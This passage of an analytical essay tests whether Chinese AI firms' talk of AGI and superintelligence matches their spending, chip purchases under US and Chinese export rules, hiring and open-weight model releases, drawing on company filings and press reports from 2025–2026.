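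In the earlier two-audience model, a public claim is more credible when it pleases investors but annoys regulators. Ma's punishment suggests that annoying Beijing can have severe consequences, so a Chinese executive's talk of ASI could be unusually informative if it risked annoying officials. But Wu described ASI as something that would improve every industry, which is close to what AI Plus calls for. If officials had no objection, he risked little. Unlike Amodei, none of the leaders in the table used these occasions to ask the government to slow the industry down.

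### What Zhipu and MiniMax told shareholders

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and the promises in its share documents carry more legal risk than those in a speech. It told investors that it was founded in 2019 to pursue innovation towards AGI in China. That aim has no date, but the budget is more concrete. China Daily (2026) reports that 70% of the proceeds would go to research on "general-purpose AI large models", including reasoning models and agents. About another 10% would go to the platform through which Zhipu sells access to its models, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*.

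The sale raised HK$4.3 billion before costs, so the research share was a little under HK$3 billion, or less than US$400 million. A company that only wanted to sell good AI services would also have to spend most of its money on models, so the split is weak evidence of a superintelligence strategy.

Zhipu's results for 2025, which it published under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas, contain an equation:

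AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

If Zhipu's models stayed as capable as they are now but customers used twice as many tokens, the "AGI commercial value" would double. By this measure, Zhipu can make progress on AGI by selling more of what it already has. OpenAI and Microsoft's old definition of AGI as a profit target had the same flaw.

Zhipu then sought 15 billion yuan from a second listing in Shanghai, again mainly for model development, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its 2025 revenue was only 724 million yuan. MiniMax earned $79 million that year and has told the market that it wants to grow from a model company into a "platform" company for the AI era. That plan describes a services business more than a search for AGI, despite Yan's promise about his salary.

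### Are Chinese companies racing to AGI?

ChinaTalk presented this dispute in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged that the sceptic had won. The believer could cite the founders of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, who had all named AGI as their goal. The sceptic replied that nobody was paying for AGI. The industry ministry had a funding programme for "AGI", but it aimed at data centres with 1,024 chips and grouped AGI with the metaverse. The Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan over five years covered robots and new materials as well as AI models.

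Part of that case is now out of date. In early 2025 OpenAI was worth about 90 times as much as any major Chinese start-up with outside investors. In July 2026 Zhipu's shares were worth more than $90 billion, and DeepSeek was seeking money at a valuation of $71 billion. The argument about the government has held up better. The national AI fund supplied about 1 billion yuan, or 2%, of DeepSeek's first round, which suggests that the state isn't trying to win a race to AGI.

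Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese firms as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and phones. It names Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that rarely talks about AGI. Counting Tang, Yan and Yang, the exceptions now include the leaders of most of China's best-known AI start-ups.

Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown research group, told NBC News in 2025 that it was "wrong" to claim China cares only about applications, because some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI. She added that the interest was mainly among smaller companies like DeepSeek, so she and ChinaTalk disagree less than their conclusions suggest. China Brief (2025), a journal on Chinese politics, goes further and argues that Beijing treats AGI and the spread of AI through the economy as mutually supporting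 goals. It cites the AI Plus plan, which links the most advanced models to industrial targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. If that is right, an emphasis on applications is poor evidence that officials have no interest in AGI.

Efficiency is just as ambiguous. Brookings itself attributes it partly to American export controls, and Liang said that DeepSeek had set aside some lines of research only because it lacked computing power. A lab that wanted AGI but couldn't get enough chips would work hard on efficiency, and so would one that only wanted to sell cheap AI. The two labs would behave differently once they had chips to spare.

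## Do Chinese spending, chip buying and hiring match the claims?

Tencent's leaders rarely mention AGI, while Alibaba's chief executive gives speeches about superintelligence. Yet Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on capex in the third quarter of 2026 (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*), and Alibaba spent 50.5 billion (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). The table compares Chinese companies' spending with how strongly their leaders talk about AGI, and includes Meta for scale.

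| Company | AGI claims | Latest known spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Strong; ASI is a stated goal | 50.5bn yuan ($7.5bn), third quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Tencent | Weak | 81.4bn yuan ($12.1bn), third quarter of 2026 | 39% |
| ByteDance | Muted, though it has an AGI research programme | Up to $70bn under discussion for 2026 | Up to about 29% |
| DeepSeek | Strongest; says it works only on AGI | Not published; raised about 51bn yuan ($7.5bn) | Unknown |
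| Moonshot | Strong | Not published | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Strong | 1.6bn yuan on research, first half of 2025 | More than 800% |
| Meta | Strong | $34.9bn, third quarter of 2026 | 54% |

ByteDance is private, so its figures are the least certain. According to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, Bloomberg's sources described the $70 billion as a ceiling under discussion, more than double the 2025 total. The same article relays a report that spending could reach $100 billion in 2027. The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* puts net profit for the first half of 2026 at $20 billion, and ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) puts the net margin at about 16.7%. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $120 billion in six months. If second-half revenue is the same, $70 billion would be 29% of the year's revenue.

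Among the three largest Chinese spenders, spending doesn't match the leaders' rhetoric. This agrees with Wen and Guo's finding that a rise in a Chinese company's AI talk does not predict a rise in its AI activity. The start-ups' spending matches their claims better, but their ratios of research spending to revenue are weaker evidence. Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue on research because it had very little revenue, as most young technology companies do.

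In dollars, Alibaba spent about a fifth as much as Meta in the third quarter. As a share of revenue it spent about a third as much, partly because its revenue includes low-margin grocery sales. But Alibaba's capex was 3.2 times its operating cash flow, while Meta's only slightly exceeded its operating cash flow, so by that measure Alibaba is taking the bigger financial risk. It can afford this for some time, because it had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June (Alibaba, 2026) and sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI.

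Tencent's third-quarter capex was unusually high. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion yuan, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026), and the company had spent 13.0 billion a year earlier. Over the first nine months of 2026, its capex was 166.2 billion yuan, or 27% of revenue. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, told investors that prepayments had been abnormally high for two quarters.

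### What came first at Alibaba

On 24 February 2025, seven months before Eddie Wu's superintelligence speech, Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (then about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over the next three years. Wu had told investors on a call four days earlier that this spending would exceed the total for the previous ten years, and had described AGI as Alibaba's main aim. The company's Hong Kong shares rose more than 14% the day after the call.

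Wu made the superintelligence speech on 24 September. He said that Alibaba would add an unspecified amount to the 380 billion yuan, and that its data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Alibaba's shares rose about 9% in Hong Kong that day. The company also announced a partnership with Nvidia at the event, so the talk of superintelligence was not the only reason for the rise.

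The speech therefore cannot explain the original plan, though AGI was part of Wu's case for it from the beginning. The speech could still have led Alibaba to spend more afterwards, and the company's accounts allow a rough test of this.

| Six months | Alibaba's capex |
|---|---|
| April to September 2025, ending with the speech | 70bn yuan |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | About 53bn yuan |
| April to September 2026 | 118bn yuan |
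| Total | About 240bn yuan |

The middle figure is an estimate. Alibaba reported that its operations brought in 76.2 billion yuan in the year to March 2026 and that free cash flow was minus 46.6 billion, which implies about 123 billion of investment. Subtracting investment in the first six months leaves about 53 billion.

Alibaba's spending fell by about a quarter in the six months after the speech, then more than doubled, so the announcement was a poor guide to the first two quarters but a good one to the next two. By September 2026, halfway through the three years that began in April 2025, Alibaba had spent about 63% of the 380 billion yuan. At the third quarter's rate, it would spend the rest by the middle of 2027. Some of the total went on things other than AI, but probably not much, since finance chief Toby Xu put AI and cloud spending at about 120 billion yuan for the year to September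 2025, nearly all of Alibaba's capex.

Higher spending doesn't always mean more computing power. Alibaba attributed its spending increase in 2026 partly to higher prices for chip components and to the timing of its purchases.

Wu's explanation of the spending doesn't depend on superintelligence. According to 饶, Wu expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years, and aims for more than $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, at a 20% margin. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, an annual rate of about 72 billion, so the payback is still a forecast.

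Wu's longer-range targets have been less reliable. In September 2026 he announced that Alibaba would have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*). Estimates cited in TMTPost's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作* put its capacity at the time at about 4 to 6 gigawatts. Citi analysts raised their forecast of Alibaba's 2029 capex by 57% in response, to 282 billion yuan.

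Two months later Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower both the target and its capex, as TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports. He said the reason was changes in government policy on computing power. The United States had tightened its rules three days earlier.

### How export controls hide ambition

A US company that spends little on chips has usually chosen to, but a Chinese company may have the money and want to buy them without having a legal seller. The US and Chinese governments have both changed what Chinese companies can buy several times.

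| When | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | Banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, then of versions Nvidia had weakened for China | Funded domestic chipmaking |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a still weaker chip, which stopped sales | |
| July to September 2025 | Let H20 sales resume, then took 15% of the revenue | Questioned the H20's security and told companies not to buy another Nvidia chip |
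| December 2025 | Agreed to allow the much stronger H200, for 25% of the revenue | Limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers |
| November 2026 | Required licences for serving Chinese companies from data centres abroad | |

The Financial Times reported Beijing's instruction about the other Nvidia chip a week before Wu's 2025 speech. The instruction may help explain why Alibaba's spending fell afterwards. Brookings expects Chinese developers to keep trailing American ones in compute, partly because of Beijing's limits on the H200.

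Export controls make low chip spending weaker evidence about a company's strategy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without controls 10% of companies with a superintelligence strategy would spend little on chips, compared with 60% of those with an AI-services strategy. Seeing low spending would then reduce the probability that a company has a superintelligence strategy from 50% to 14%. If controls forced most companies to spend little, so that the figures were 80% and 95%, seeing low spending would reduce the probability only from 50% to 46%.

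Beijing's pressure also makes the choice of supplier hard to interpret. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance raised its 2026 capex plan by at least 25% in May and gave domestic chips a larger share. It shifted toward domestic chips partly to reduce political risk and partly because the government wanted it to. A company choosing chips only to train the strongest model might have chosen differently.

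Chinese suppliers can't simply replace Nvidia. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. On paper, each has about four fifths of the computing power of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. All of China would have to share them, while SpaceX alone was renting about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic in June.

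The shortage may get worse. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding, and Taiwan's TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies got round the ban on imports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. One customer accounted for 69% of the revenue of DayOne, a Singaporean data centre company, in the first half of 2026. Reuters believes the customer was probably ByteDance (reported in 황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). This rent often doesn't appear as capex in the customer's accounts, so capex figures can understate how much companies that train their models abroad spend on computing.

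On 16 November, the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in data centres abroad. According to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a data centre serving companies based in China now needs a licence if its chips' combined computing power exceeds 12 million on a US measure called "aggregate TPP". Operators that had Chinese customers when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain one. Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though companies based in the US are exempt if they report every month.

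The threshold of 12 million units is low, equal to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same rating, nearly three times the threshold.

The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could help outsiders infer how ByteDance and Alibaba use the computing power they rent abroad, since both need a great deal of it to choose the videos and products people see. If they kept renting as much without new licences, most of that capacity had probably been used for recommendations. If their rentals collapsed, more of it had probably been used to train or run AI models.

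Early signs suggest that the rule hurts model developers. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told partners in the region it was temporarily suspending shipments. AsiaOne reports that Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that its major releases could take more than a year each instead of six months. Both companies have a reason to blame Washington for delays, but investors would also take such a warning as a sign that the business is in trouble.

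### Evidence that survives the shortage

When companies can't buy what they want, the money they planned to spend but didn't is still useful evidence. In 2025 Tencent told investors to expect capital expenditure in the low teens as a percentage of revenue. That November it said the total would be lower because the supply of AI chips had changed. It had spent about 11% of revenue in the first nine months. When it found more supply in 2026 it spent far more, which suggests that a lack of chips had been holding it back.

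Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. AsiaOne's sources say that it may move up to half of that budget to Chinese suppliers, and most of the rest if it loses access to Nvidia's chips altogether. If Tencent moves the money, it still wants the computing power. One source also expected its total spending to fall in 2027, whereas Mitchell had told investors that quarterly payments would stay near their peak. If the source is right, outsiders will need to find out whether Tencent cancelled the rest of its budget or couldn't find chips to buy.

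Orders placed while sales were legal are also evidence of demand. The Information reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025. After Trump agreed to allow H200 sales, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips for 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so true demand was probably lower. Tencent was among the H20 buyers, so large orders are not a sign of unusual belief in AGI.

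The type of chip may be more informative than the number. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it is much better suited to answering customers' questions than to training large models. A company that bought H20s for its customers and rented stronger chips abroad was probably doing both. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, made a similar distinction in November, when he told investors that Chinese chips could fully support serving customers but that the new limits would affect training, and that Tencent's next model might take longer.

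The best measure would be the share of scarce chips that goes to research, because each chip a company gives to researchers is one it can't use for customers. None of the Chinese companies publishes this figure, but Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a rare description of the split at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said OpenAI put a huge amount of computing power into next-generation research, while meeting customers' demands used up most of his side's. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

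Lin's account fits an AI-services strategy, and he had little reason to understate Alibaba's ambitions. But he might have been arguing for a bigger research budget, and a company pursuing superintelligence could also have served its customers first because it needed their money.

Tencent said in late 2025 that it was giving its own uses of chips priority over renting them to customers, and that its cloud business would have grown faster with more supply. The company gave up revenue by doing this, but its own uses include advertising and its WeChat messaging app as well as research. DeepSeek's choice is clearer because it doesn't try to earn much more than its costs. But it has also dropped some lines of research for lack of computing power, so even its actions don't fully show what it would do with more.

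Alibaba's accounts give a partial view of its spending on models. Its AI Labs and Applications division lost 13.9 billion yuan on revenue of 3.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and 10.5 billion on revenue of 4.4 billion in the third. The division includes Alibaba's research labs and the Qwen app, and Alibaba blamed the losses partly on the rising cost of answering the app's users. A company competing for chatbot customers could lose as much without any interest in ASI.

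### Hiring and pay

Tencent and ByteDance both recruited senior researchers from American labs, although their leaders say less about AGI than Alibaba's do. In early 2025, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind who had spent 17 years at Google. He took charge of basic research at Seed, ByteDance's AI model group.

Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, where he had worked on AI agents. Bloomberg reported the move in September 2025 and said some pay packages at Tencent ran as high as 100 million yuan, about $14 million. Tencent called the report a rumour, but in December it named Yao chief AI scientist, reporting to Lau. The denial was unreliable about the hire, though nobody has confirmed the pay. Even if Yao received 100 million yuan, that would equal about three hours of Tencent's capex in the third quarter of 2026.

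Yao's position is more informative than his pay. Tencent put a researcher in his twenties in charge of its language models and the systems that train them, and had him report directly to its president. A company content to use other people's models would not need to do that. But Tencent had fallen behind ByteDance and Alibaba in models by then, so the need to catch up is enough to explain the appointment.

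Lin, Alibaba's best-known model builder, announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down, two months after his remarks about computing power. Several colleagues left around the same time. Lin gave no reasons in the announcement, but Chinese media linked his departure to a reorganisation of the team and the arrival of Zhou Hao, a researcher from Google DeepMind. Wu told staff that Zhou Jingren would remain head of the lab, and set up a group that included himself to direct the company's resources to its models.

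A chief executive's time is scarce, so Wu's personal involvement is better evidence of commitment than another speech. His next step suggests a focus on services. By the second quarter Alibaba had put its model labs in the same division as the Qwen app and QwenWork, its office assistant. Alibaba said it wanted to connect everything from model research to products for consumers and businesses. A lab devoted to ASI would more likely want protection from the demands of an app that loses billions.

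Pay has risen across the industry. ByteDance told staff in December 2025 that it would spend 35% more on bonuses than the year before, with the increase going to employees in general, not only those working on AI. Like Yan Junjie's gift of shares to MiniMax's staff, this is probably better evidence of competition for researchers than of what the researchers are building.

### Giving models away

Most leading Chinese developers have released their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. An American lab that expected its next model to bring a decisive advantage would be reluctant to give that model to competitors. Open release might therefore look like evidence against a superintelligence strategy.

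Moonshot shows why that inference is weak. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released the weights 12 days later, even though its founder has called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi was the best open model in early December and about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Releasing weights from that position gives the leaders little they don't already have. In return, Moonshot gets attention, outside developers who improve its software, and researchers who want their work to be public.

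A chip shortage further reduces what Moonshot loses by releasing its model's weights. Suppose it can answer 20 million requests a day and customers want to send 100 million. If it keeps the model closed, it can sell only 20 million. If it releases the weights, other companies can serve the remaining 80 million while Moonshot still sells its 20 million, though perhaps at a lower price. The release would cost Moonshot much more if it had enough chips to serve everyone itself.

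The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before the release, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is modest evidence that the company worries about misuse, but a seller of AI services would worry about it too.

Brookings describes the usual Chinese approach as giving models away to win users and then charging for services built around them. Alibaba, for example, earns money when a company that has built its software on Qwen rents Alibaba's machines to run it. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its flagship model, but it did not release those of the model's successor, Qwen4-Max.

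Alibaba may have kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed because it now has a model good enough to be worth protecting, or because its AI division was losing more than 10 billion yuan a quarter and needed paying customers. Google has long kept its best models closed and given away smaller ones for commercial reasons. Alibaba still sells access to Qwen4-Max, so the closed weights aren't evidence that it is reserving its best model for building a successor. Ending those sales and giving its researchers the scarce chips that had served the model would be stronger evidence of a superintelligence strategy.
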